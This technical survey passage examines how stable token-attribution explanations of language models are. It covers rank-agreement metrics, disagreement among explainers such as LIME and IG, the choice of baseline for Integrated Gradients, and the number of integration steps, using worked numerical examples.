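$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_t d_t^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

In the film example, "loved" and "thin" swap places, as do "plot" and "I". Each of these four tokens moves by one rank, so the correlation is 1 − 24/504 = 0.95. Ranking by signed score instead gives 0.62, mainly because "but" falls from second place to seventh. A reported correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless the author says which ranking it uses.

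For long texts, the more serious problem is that a rank correlation mostly compares tokens that nobody reports. A 400-token prompt has 79,800 pairs of tokens, and 97.5% of them contain no token from the top five. If the second explainer swaps the tokens ranked 1 to 5 with those ranked 6 to 10 and leaves the rest alone, the two top-5 lists share no tokens, yet Spearman's correlation is 0.99998. If it instead keeps the top five in place and randomly shuffles the other 395, the lists overlap perfectly, but the correlation averages 0.04. When those 395 scores are all close to zero, their order is mostly noise, so the correlation mostly reflects noise too.

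One solution is to correlate only the tokens that appear on at least one list. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) does this with features of patient records. It gives any feature missing from one list the rank k + 1 on that list, then computes Kendall's correlation. For the film lists, this leaves six tokens, which form 15 pairs. Of these, 13 are in the same order on both lists, so the correlation is 0.73 instead of 0.86.

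Agreement can also be measured by ranking units larger than tokens. *XU-RS* (2026) checks repeated attributions for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions. It adds up the absolute scores in each of six sections of the prompt (the question, the four options and the "Answer:" prefix) and requires a median Spearman correlation of at least 0.90 between the section rankings. With six sections, swapping one pair of neighbours gives 0.94, and swapping two separate pairs gives 0.89. For tokens, it requires a mean overlap of at least 0.75 at k = 20. *XU-RS* notes that these criteria test agreement between repeated calculations, not whether the attributions explain anything meaningful.

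### Ties, synonyms and near misses

Replacing "plot" with "I" lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.80, although the first explainer gave them almost the same score, 0.10 and 0.08. The overlap would fall by the same amount if the scores were 2 and 0.08. Scores can also tie exactly. For example, when leave-one-out gives both "dreadful" and "awful" a score of zero, their order depends on the sorting code.

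Rank correlations have standard corrections for exact ties. Spearman's gives tied tokens their average rank, and Kendall's tau-b adjusts the denominator. Neither correction helps with near-ties. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of two almost identical sets of scores that have a Pearson correlation (the ordinary correlation of the scores themselves) of 1 but very different ranks. In the paper's opposite example, the ranks by absolute value match perfectly, but the Pearson correlation is −0.83.

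A simple way to allow for near-ties is to calculate how much of one explainer's attribution the other's list captures. Under the first explainer, the second list's tokens have a combined absolute score of 3.93. The most any five tokens can have is 3.95, the first list's total, so the second list captures 99.5%. Scoring the first list under the second explainer gives 99.2%. By this measure, the swap of "plot" and "I" hardly matters. Because the measure uses absolute scores, it still doesn't reflect the changed sign of "but", so sign agreement has to be reported separately.

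Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives credit for small changes in order. It averages the overlap at every depth d, with weights that shrink by a factor p at each step:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

$A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top d tokens of the two lists. For the film lists, the overlaps at depths 1 to 5 are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0.8. If the weights are rescaled to sum to one over these five depths, p = 0.9 gives 0.72 and p = 0.5 gives 0.48, because a smaller p puts more weight on the first token, where the lists differ. The result therefore has to be reported with the value of p.

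*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) compares several measures for testing LIME's stability and chooses rank-biased overlap (RBO). In its simulation of 50,000 orderings of 50 features, RBO varied smoothly, while the other measures gave zero similarity for more than half of the orderings.

Jaccard similarity counts synonyms as different words, so it can understate agreement when the text has been reworded. If one list is "dreadful", "film" and "plot" and the other is "awful", "movie" and "plot", the Jaccard similarity is 1/5 = 0.20, though most readers would say the lists give the same reason. *Quantifying True Robustness* (2025) proposes partial credit for such pairs, and *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) extends the idea to Kendall's correlation, RBO and other measures. For Jaccard, the numerator becomes the sum of the similarities between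 each word on the first list and its partner on the second, with identical words counting as 1, and the denominator stays the same. If "dreadful" and "awful" have a similarity of 0.8 and "film" and "movie" 0.9, the result is (0.8 + 0.9 + 1)/5 = 0.54.

Reporting the plain and weighted scores together is best because the weighted score can hide a real difference in how the model works. The thesaurus behind it reflects which words people consider similar, but a classifier may respond strongly to "film" and hardly at all to "movie".

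### How far explainers disagree

In their text experiment, Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network, to sort news items into four topics. They applied six explainers to 7,600 test items: LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampled version of Shapley values), the plain gradient, gradient times input, IG, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They used enough samples that adding more hardly changed the scores, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement.

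With k = 11, a quarter of the average text length, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of explainers. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features, which is too strong, because a token that moves from third place to fourth counts as a failure and random lists would have a rank agreement of only about 1/44 = 0.02. Overlap is a better measure of whether the lists contain the same tokens. The plain gradient and gradient times input, one of the better pairs, had an overlap of 0.61. The overlap expected by chance was about 0.25, so the chance-corrected score is about 0.48, which is poor for two methods that start from the same gradient.

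They also found more disagreement on text than on tabular data, and suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features. Part of this difference is due to chance. On one of the tables, they compared the top five of seven features, and two lists of five chosen at random would share 71% of their features on average.

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations from that table and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7%. They often chose a method because of the theory behind it or its publication date, or because its explanation better matched their intuition. An explanation can match intuition and still be wrong about the model, so these preferences are a bad way to find out what the model did.

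Agreement on newer classifiers doesn't look much better. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, compared the top-20 lists of five explainers on a BERT-style model with about 400 million parameters. The mean Jaccard was 0.27, so two lists shared about 43% of their tokens, and individual pairs ranged from 0.036 to 0.529. (Two lists of 20 different tokens can't have a Jaccard of 0.529, since 13 shared tokens give 0.48 and 14 give 0.54. The lists were probably shorter than 20 after repeated words were merged.)

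Agreement was highest for an abstract about cancer (0.33) and lowest for one in a vague "general pathological" category (0.17), which the model rarely identified correctly. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues infer that explainers agree more when the model is more reliable. That may be true, but they compared lists for only five abstracts, one per category, and the model had classified all five correctly. They acknowledge that the comparison needs more texts.

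There is less evidence for generative language models. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are small compared with the leading models of 2026. A model answered a multiple-choice question and then wrote five explanations of its answer. They attributed the answer and each explanation to the tokens of the prompt, and scored each explanation by the Spearman correlation between its attributions and those of the answer. They did this with LIME and with a version of IG, and compared how the two methods ranked the same five explanations on 10,880 questions.

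LIME and IG chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 0.6. Admoni and colleagues call this "moderate agreement", but random rankings of five items would give the same values on average. When they fine-tuned the models to score better under one explainer, the gains mostly did not appear under the others. The choice of explainer can therefore decide which explanation looks most consistent with the answer. However, the comparison ranks whole explanations, so it doesn't measure how many tokens two top-k lists would share. Small differences in token scores could be enough to reorder five similar explanations.

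None of this proves that any of the explainers is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods share the same baseline, path, perturbations and rule for valuing a partial input. Otherwise they compute different quantities, which need not agree. It recommends first checking that the methods explain the same output and use the same units. The medical comparison would fail that check, because occlusion measured a change in probability while gradient times input used the gradient of a logit.

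This argument is correct, but it doesn't justify the way people use the lists. Analysts usually present the top five tokens as the reason for an output, not as the five that score highest under one formula. If another reasonable formula gives a different five, the first list isn't *the* reason, even if both calculations are right.

Agreement doesn't prove much, because it depends on the model as well as the explainers. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained small networks on tabular data with a penalty for disagreement between the plain gradient and IG. On housing data, the pairwise rank agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56% to 79%, although the penalty used neither method. The penalty may have pushed the networks towards linear functions, which have the same gradient everywhere, so the plain gradient equals the average gradient used by IG.

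## The baseline: what the input is compared with

IG divides the difference between the target's value at the input and its value at the baseline among the tokens, so every IG explanation is relative to the baseline. Suppose the target is the logit for "negative" minus the logit for "positive", and a review scores 2.0. If the analyst compares it with film reviews that average 0.1, the token scores sum to 1.9 and explain why this review is more negative than most. If the analyst compares it with negative reviews that average 1.8, the scores sum to 0.2 and explain how it differs from other negative reviews. The two top-k lists would both be correct, even if "dreadful" came first in one and was missing from the other.

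Most analysts want to compare a text with an input that carries no information, rather than with other texts, but it isn't obvious which input that is for a language model.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a target near zero. When the target is near zero at the baseline, the scores sum to roughly the target's value at the input, so a reader can ignore the baseline. The baseline also needs to be free of signal because an input that contains signal can still give a near-zero target. For example, somebody could slightly alter a picture of a microscope until a network's score for "elephant" is zero, but attributions computed from that baseline would partly reflect the altered microscope.

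The near-zero rule was meant for targets between 0 and 1 and doesn't suit every target used with language models. A single logit of zero has no special meaning, because adding the same constant to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. A log-probability of zero means the output has a probability of 1. The rule makes sense for a difference between two logits, where zero means the two outputs are equally likely.

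### How the baseline reorders tokens

A linear model shows the effect most simply. Let the target be

$$F(x) = \sum_i w \cdot x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $w$ is a fixed list of weights. Use the same baseline vector $b$ at every position. The gradient for each token is $w$ everywhere on the path, so its average is also $w$, and IG gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = w \cdot (x_i - b) = w \cdot x_i - w \cdot b$$

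The baseline therefore subtracts the same number, $w \cdot b$, from every token's score. For three tokens with $w \cdot x_i$ equal to 3, 1 and −2, the results are:

| | $w \cdot b = 0$ | $w \cdot b = 1$ | $w \cdot b = -1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Token 3 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Order by absolute value | 1, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Order by signed value | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

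Moving $w \cdot b$ from 0 to 1 changes which token comes first by absolute value. Moving it to −1 changes which tokens are in the top two. Ranking by absolute value orders tokens by how far their contributions are from $w \cdot b$, so two tokens change places when $w \cdot b$ passes the midpoint between their contributions, which is 0.5 for tokens 1 and 3. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the signed order.

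A transformer lacks this protection because the effect of one token depends on the others. Attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, multiplies weights computed from some tokens by content taken from others. The simplest function with this property is a product, $F(x) = x_1 x_2$, with one number per token. Let the input be $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$.

With a baseline of 1 for both tokens, the second token doesn't move, so its score is 0. The first token moves by 2 while its slope, $x_2$, stays at 1, so its score is 2. With a baseline of −1 for both, the first token's slope goes from −1 to 1 and averages 0, so its score is 0. The second token moves by 2 and its slope averages 1, so its score is 2.

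The signed order has reversed, although in both cases the target at the baseline is 1 and the scores sum to 2. Following the near-zero rule and checking the target at the baseline would therefore not distinguish these two baselines.

### Zero, padding, mask and average embeddings

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so in the limit an embedding of length zero represents no importance. They acknowledged that, unlike the black image they used for pictures, this baseline doesn't correspond to any real input. The argument is weaker for Llama and many other current models, which rescale each token's vector before the first attention layer, so its length matters less.

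Doubts about the zero baseline predate current models. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no recognizable pattern in the IG scores for a question-answering model and suspected that the zero baseline was the cause, but called the choice of a better one an open problem.

The padding token is a filler that brings the texts in a batch to the same length. It may not be a neutral baseline, even though models normally ignore it. An ignored token has no gradient, so an analyst who uses padding as a baseline has to let the model read it, and the model may never have learned what to do with it. Enguehard (2023) argues in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that an untrained padding embedding could be close to some words and far from others. This matters because a word whose embedding equals the baseline vector gets an IG score of zero, however much the model relies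 on it.

Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, tested what happens when language models do read padding. They put up to 128 padding tokens in front of prompts for ten Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of up to 13 billion parameters. Four or more padding tokens made the answers of both Llama 2 models and the smallest of the older Qwen models much worse. Padding hardly affected the Gemma models. In IG, the padding replaces the prompt instead of preceding it, but these results show that padding isn't automatically neutral and that its effect differs between models.

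BERT-style models have a more promising candidate, the mask token. In pretraining, this token replaces randomly chosen words, which the model learns to predict from the context. Enguehard argues that its embedding should therefore be about equally close to every word. However, the token also marks where a word is missing, and the model may predict that word from the context. In "The film was [blank], the worst I have ever seen", the rest of the sentence makes a negative word likely. The hidden word could then get a low score just because its neighbours already implied it.

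BERT's pretraining also selected only about 15% of the tokens in each sequence for prediction, so a text made entirely of mask tokens is unlike anything the model saw in pretraining. GPT-style models usually have no mask token. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) suggests using the zero embedding or the padding token for them. However, some developers reuse the end-of-text token as padding, and that token has a definite meaning of its own.

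Bastings and colleagues list two other options, the unknown token and the average embedding. The unknown token stands for text that the tokenizer can't represent. Such text is rare with current tokenizers, so a model has little opportunity to learn from the token. The average embedding, which is the mean over the vocabulary, avoids favouring any one word as the reference. But it isn't the embedding of a real token, and words near the average tend to get small scores.

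A different approach is to choose the baseline by the model's output. A maximum-entropy baseline is an input for which the model's probabilities are as even as possible, in other words one that maximizes

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of output $c$. For a two-class classifier, this means probabilities of one half each, which is a reasonable definition of "undecided". But many inputs can produce the same output, and as the product example shows, they can lead to opposite rankings. An automatic search for such an input might also find something like the altered microscope. For a model that continues text, even probabilities aren't a sign of ignorance in the first place. A model that knew nothing about the context should still expect "the" more often than "Catalonia".

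### Averaging over real texts

Expected Gradients avoids choosing a single baseline by averaging over many. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) defines it as

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

$D$ is a collection of reference inputs, normally the training data, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A program estimates the average by repeatedly drawing a reference input and a value of $\alpha$, computing the expression in brackets, and averaging the results. This estimate has a sampling error that depends on the explainer seed. With the exact average, the scores sum to the target at the input minus the average target over the reference inputs.

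Other attribution methods can be averaged in the same way. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) recommends this to keep any one baseline from dominating the result, and describes adding random noise to the input as a common way to generate the baselines. But noisy copies of a negative review are probably still negative, so the scores describe small changes to that review rather than its difference from a typical one.

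Text is also harder to compare with a reference than tabular data, because tokens in the same position in two texts have no particular relation to each other. In a table, the third column might be a person's age in every row, so comparing one person's age with the ages of others makes sense. If a review has "loved" where the reference text has "Tuesday", the method measures the effect of changing "Tuesday" to "loved". Averaging over many references makes the choice of "Tuesday" less important, but the texts also differ in length, so the analyst has to cut or pad them to match.

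A clear advantage of using real texts as baselines is that the model's output at the baseline is a response to something it could encounter. The points between the baseline and the input are still mixtures, such as an embedding halfway between "Tuesday" and "loved", so real baselines solve only part of the problem of unnatural inputs.

### A separate baseline for each word

Ordinary IG changes all the tokens together. Halfway along the path, every word in "The plot was thin but I loved it" is half replaced, so the gradient for "loved" comes from a sentence in which "plot" and "thin" are only half present. Enguehard's Sequential IG changes one word at a time and leaves the others intact. For coordinate $j$ of word $i$, it computes

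$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}^{\,i}_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(\bar{x}^{\,i} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^{\,i})\bigr)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

where $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ is the original text with only word $i$ replaced by the mask token. The word's score is the sum over its coordinates, and the method divides all the scores by one common number to normalize them. Before this normalization, completeness holds for each word separately:

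$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{\,i})$$

The scores of different words don't generally sum to the difference between the full text and a fully masked one.

The right-hand side of this equation is the leave-one-out score of word $i$, with a mask token in place of the missing word. The normalization doesn't change the order, so Sequential IG with an exact integral must produce the same ranking as leave-one-out, which requires much less computation. Enguehard compares Sequential IG with five other methods, but not with leave-one-out.

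The equivalence also means that Sequential IG shares leave-one-out's weakness with redundant words, such as "dreadful" and "awful" in the same review.

### Deleting and replacing tokens

Removal methods also require a choice of baseline, because a token can be either deleted or replaced with another. In the linear model, deleting token $i$ lowers the target by $w \cdot x_i$, which is the IG score when $w \cdot b = 0$. Replacing the token with one whose embedding is $b$ lowers the target by $w \cdot x_i - w \cdot b$, which is the IG score with $b$ as the baseline. The reorderings in the table above therefore also apply to leave-one-out.

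In a transformer, deletion also shortens the text and moves every later token forward by one position. It can leave a fluent sentence with a different meaning, as when "this is not good" becomes "this is good". Replacement keeps the positions but requires a substitute. Replacing "dreadful" with "wonderful" would probably change the target more than replacing it with "ordinary", and neither is obviously the correct way to represent the word's absence.

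A comparison of several methods can easily mix different baselines. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) used a zero vector as the baseline for IG, the mask token for leave-one-out, and deletion for LIME, all on BERT. Each is a normal setting for its method. But if the resulting lists differ, a reader can't tell from the lists alone how much of the difference is due to the methods and how much to the three ways of representing a missing word.

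### What happens when the baseline changes

Sinha Roy and Kundu measured a model's output on texts consisting only of mask tokens or only of padding tokens:

| Maximum length in tokens | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

Sinha Roy and Kundu don't name the model next to these figures, but their experiments used BERT and DistilBERT. The values above 1 can't be probabilities, so the outputs are presumably logits. They conclude that the mask token is the better baseline because its output is closer to zero. That holds for the longer texts, but at a length of one token the two baselines' outputs are about equally far from zero. A near-zero logit is also weak evidence of neutrality, for the reason given earlier.

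You can't tell from the table how much the choice of baseline would change a top-k list. If a 100-token text has a target of 3.00, its scores sum to 2.93 with the mask baseline and 1.88 with padding, a difference of 1.05, or about 0.01 per token. In a linear model, every score would shift by that amount, which would matter only if the kth score and the next one were very close. But a transformer can concentrate the difference in a few tokens.

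Enguehard's experiments offer better evidence. He fine-tuned or obtained three BERT-size classifiers for each of three collections of film reviews and ran IG with both baselines. To judge the results, he used comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the model's prediction when the top 20% of tokens are masked. A larger drop suggests that the list contains tokens the model needs. The table gives IG's comprehensiveness with padding, followed by its comprehensiveness with the mask token:

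| Reviews | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST2 | 0.251, 0.445 | 0.227, 0.405 | 0.235, 0.345 |
| IMDB | 0.186, 0.534 | 0.169, 0.441 | 0.117, 0.302 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.208, 0.341 | 0.151, 0.354 | 0.201, 0.307 |

IG did better with the mask token as its baseline in all nine cases, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.9. Gradient times input, which has no baseline, had nearly the same comprehensiveness in both sets of results, so the test itself doesn't seem to have changed. Comprehensiveness depends on which tokens are in the top 20%, so IG must often have selected different tokens to produce differences this large, though we can't tell how many from the scores.

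The choice of baseline also affected which method scored higher. Discretized IG replaces ordinary IG's straight path with one that passes close to the embeddings of real words. It had higher comprehensiveness than ordinary IG in all nine cases when the baseline was padding, but lower comprehensiveness in all nine when the baseline was the mask token.

Enguehard describes Sequential IG as robust to the choice between the mask and padding tokens. This is mostly right, but for RoBERTa on IMDB the method's comprehensiveness fell from 0.404 with the mask token to 0.291 with padding.

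Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. They compared zero, mask, padding and average-embedding baselines on four collections of short texts, using BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. All four baselines had similar comprehensiveness, though the mask token was slightly but consistently worse than the other three, which were about equal. They chose the zero baseline because it also gave the output closest to zero at most text lengths.

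The type of model can't be the whole explanation for this conflict, because Enguehard's RoBERTa classifiers clearly favoured the mask token over padding. The two experiments also differ in the task, the texts and the number of integration steps, and neither isolates the cause. It would be wrong to take from either one a general rule that the mask token is good or bad. (Tests with planted clues, which allow a more direct check of zero and mask baselines, belong with the evidence on faithfulness.)

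Aghababaei and colleagues also don't show that the lists were stable. Two lists can contain different tokens and still have the same comprehensiveness, especially if a text has several words that support the same rating. Showing stability requires comparing the lists themselves, for example by overlap at k.

None of these experiments reports that overlap, and no such measurement has turned up for current large language models. *GrAInS* (2025) found IG the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried on language and vision-language models, and it gives masked and zero embeddings as examples of baselines. That result compares IG with other methods, so it doesn't show how much IG's top tokens depend on the baseline.

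In a larger comparison on images, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested its own variant of IG with twelve baselines, including solid colours, noise and blurred copies of the input. It found that their effects depended on the model, with none consistently best. On one measure, replacing a zero baseline with uniform noise improved the score from 0.591 to 0.618 for one network but worsened it from 0.489 to 0.455 for another. If text models behave the same way, a baseline that works well on BERT may not work well on Llama.

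### Whether any baseline is neutral

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that no neutral baseline can be found for a standard autoregressive model, which is trained to predict each token from the tokens before it. Measuring what a token contributes requires the model's output when that token is absent, but ordinary next-token training doesn't teach the model a state that means "no information at this position". The analyst therefore has to supply an input unlike the training data, and the change in output reflects both the token's contribution and how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs.

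Madsen and colleagues' solution is to include masked inputs in training. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing texts in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, has been masked. It therefore treats a text as an ordinary input whether one token is masked or nearly all of them are. Madsen and colleagues have an interest in this conclusion because it favours their own model, but the argument about standard training doesn't depend on how well Steerling-8B works.

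This argument shows only that the output at an untrained baseline may be misleading, not how much it distorts a list of tokens. Models often give sensible outputs for inputs unlike those they were trained on, and the zero baseline was no worse than the others on BERTAgent. Training the mask token also doesn't cover IG's whole path, because the model is never trained on embeddings that are half mask and half word. Madsen and colleagues avoid these mixtures by scoring a token by the change in output when the mask replaces it, but this is leave-one-out again and has the same weakness.

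A method can also do without a baseline. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scores a token by how far a tiny change in its embedding could move the model's prediction. On two benchmarks and six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, two versions of this approach did better than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings. Madsen and colleagues object that people usually want to know what would happen if a word were removed, and a gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change, predicts that only if the model is close to linear all the way from the original input to the one without the word.

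Another reply to Madsen and colleagues is that a neutral baseline isn't necessary, since different legitimate questions call for different baselines. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which is about physical systems, supports this view by counting an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because "it states the question being asked". It also warns that a baseline representing a state that never occurs may be a problem, so its defence of explicit baselines applies better to a set of real reviews than to a row of zeros.

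The reply is right about the two comparisons at the start of this section. Comparing with an average review and comparing with an average negative review address different questions, so the lists differ and neither is wrong. The reply doesn't apply to the zero and padding baselines, because an analyst who picks either one usually means "no information" by it. If "thin" is on only one of those two lists, the analyst has two answers to the same question and no good reason to report only one.

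## The number of integration steps

Once an analyst has fixed the model, text, target and baseline, each token has one exact IG score. A computer can only approximate that score, and the number of steps controls how accurate the approximation is. If 20 steps and 2,000 steps give different lists, the difference is numerical error, which more steps will usually remove. The choice of baseline is a different problem, because two reasonable baselines can give different lists.

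The recommended number of steps varies widely. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that IG can operate with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. Aghababaei and colleagues give 20 to 1,000 as the reference range for transformers and add that the right number depends largely on the application. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, so 1,000 steps take 50 times as much computation as 20.

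### The Riemann sum and the completeness error

For one token, let $g(\alpha)$ be the slope times the distance from baseline to input, added up over the token's coordinates, at the point $\alpha$ of the path. The exact score is the area under $g$ between 0 and 1. IG approximates this area with a Riemann sum, which is the total area of $m$ rectangles of width $1/m$, each as high as $g$ at its right-hand edge:

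$$\int_0^1 g(\alpha)\,d\alpha \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g\!\left(\frac{j}{m}\right)$$

If $g$ changes smoothly, the error is about $(g(1) - g(0))/2m$, so doubling the number of steps halves it. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports this rate for its own variant of IG on synthetic data. Since each token has its own $g$, the errors differ between tokens, and tokens with similar scores can swap ranks. The trapezoidal rule, which gives the two ends of the path half the weight of the other points, removes this leading error but needs one extra gradient.

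Nobody knows the exact score of a token in a large model, but completeness gives the exact total from just two model runs, one on the input and one on the baseline. The completeness error is the difference between the sum of the computed scores and this total:

$$\delta = \sum_i \widetilde{\mathrm{IG}}_i(x) - \bigl[F(x) - F(x')\bigr]$$

Authors often divide its absolute value by that of the output difference, $F(x) - F(x')$, and aim for a result below 5%.

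Suppose a text has two tokens. For token A, $g$ is 0.30 along the whole path, so A scores 0.30 with any number of steps. For token B, $g$ is 25 when $\alpha$ is above 0.14 and at most 0.16, and 0 elsewhere. B's true score is 25 × 0.02 = 0.50, so B should come first. The true total is 0.80.

| Steps | A | B | Total | Completeness error | First token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.50 | A |
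| 20 | 0.30 | 1.25 | 1.55 | +0.75 | B |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | B |

With 10 steps, the sample points are 0.1, 0.2 and so on. None of them falls in the interval where B matters, so B scores 0. With 20 steps, the point 0.15 falls inside it, and a rectangle of height 25 and width 0.05 gives B a score of 1.25. With 100 steps, the points 0.15 and 0.16 both fall inside it, and B gets its true score. Going from 10 to 20 steps corrects the order even though it makes the total worse. (Sampled explainers can also give the right order with inaccurate values.)

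### A correct total with a wrong order

Suppose the true scores of two tokens are 0.5 and 0.3, but the computed scores are 0.3 and 0.5. Both pairs sum to 0.8, so the completeness error is zero even though the order is wrong.

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) includes a short proof that explains why this can happen. By the chain rule, the sum of $g$ over all tokens is the rate at which the target changes along the path. The completeness error is the error in approximating the area under the curve of that sum. If one token's $g$ rises sharply at some point and another's falls by the same amount, the sum stays smooth, and a few steps are enough to get the total right while both scores are wrong. Attention could plausibly cause this, because it divides a fixed amount of weight among the tokens, so one token gains weight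 only when others lose it.

Two tokens swap places when the difference between their errors is larger than the gap between their scores. Here the errors are −0.2 and +0.2, so they differ by 0.4, while the gap is only 0.2. The completeness error measures the sum of the errors, which is zero. A small completeness error is necessary but not sufficient for accurate scores. It isn't necessary for the right order, which the 20-step row above has even though its completeness error is not small.

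### How many steps BERT-size classifiers need

Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) report the most detailed measurements for text in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*. They fine-tuned the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on three datasets: AG News (news articles on four topics), 20 News (20 topics) and SST-2 (positive or negative sentiment). They drew 100 test texts at random from each dataset, used a maximum-entropy baseline, and computed the completeness error as a percentage of the output difference.

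For BERT-large on AG News, the error came within 5% by 100 steps for more than 60 of the 100 texts, and by 1,000 steps for 98. The other models were similar. The table shows how many of the 100 texts never came within 5% in the first 1,000 steps:

| Dataset | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 News | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
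| SST-2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Longer texts don't seem to cause the failures. Makino and colleagues capped texts at a length of 20 for SST-2, which has the most failures, and at 200 for 20 News, which has the fewest.

A few texts had very large errors, and for BERT-large on AG News some were still above 700% at 5,000 steps. Adding steps didn't reliably reduce the error, which could rise and fall sharply for a single text. The table may therefore slightly understate the failures, because a text counts as a success once its error first comes within 5%, even if more steps would take it back outside that range.

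Makino and colleagues explain this by the shape of the gradient. Along most of the path it is close to zero, and it changes sharply only at certain points, which differ from text to text. For one text, the error was largest at 270 steps and smallest at 870, because the coarser grid missed a large gradient that the finer one caught. They also tried Gauss-Legendre integration, which spaces the points unevenly and is very accurate for smooth curves, but the plain Riemann sum did consistently better. That fits the idea that the gradients have spikes. (Their printed formula adds up $m + 1$ points but gives each a weight of $1/m$. If their code does the same, even a constant slope comes out 1% too high at 100 steps.)

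The percentages are hard to interpret because the output difference can be small. If the target is only 0.01 higher for the text than for the baseline, an absolute error of 0.07 counts as 700%. Makino and colleagues don't report the differences, so it's unclear how many of the extreme percentages come from small ones. With four topics, a maximum-entropy baseline gives each topic a probability of about 0.25. If the target is a probability, a confident prediction differs from the baseline by about 0.75, so a small difference could explain the extreme errors only for texts the classifier was unsure about.

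They also didn't measure the overlap between top-k lists at different numbers of steps, so the results don't show how often the list was wrong. But their examples suggest that a large error can affect the list. When they coloured the words of badly approximated texts by score, the error was concentrated in a few words, some of which received contributions that disappeared with a better number of steps. Such an error can put a word on the list that doesn't belong there, whereas the same total error spread over 50 words might not change the list.

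### Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters

In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) ran a convergence test on four generative models: Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They wanted to give each model the five input words that mattered most for its answer, so that it could revise its written explanation. They used the end-of-sequence token as the baseline and tried nine step counts between 100 and 1,500 on 100 questions from each of three datasets.

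For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the completeness error hardly changed beyond about 500 steps. For Qwen, it varied more and took longer to settle, which Wang and Atanasova suggest may be due to differences in architecture. They used 500 steps for the first three models and 1,000 for Qwen. By this standard, the 50 steps that many analysts use would be far too few, even for models that are small compared with the leading ones of 2026.

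However, the test covered only the completeness error, not whether the five words stayed the same. Another reason the words could change despite a small completeness error is that completeness holds for signed scores, whereas Wang and Atanasova took the absolute value of each score before summing over all the tokens of the answer. Their final results don't show whether the words were stable either. After three rounds of revision, 36.3% of the explanations still failed their test of faithfulness with words chosen by IG, and 36.0% with words chosen by attention weights, a quite different method. If changing the method makes so little difference, a few wrong words from too few steps would probably go unnoticed.

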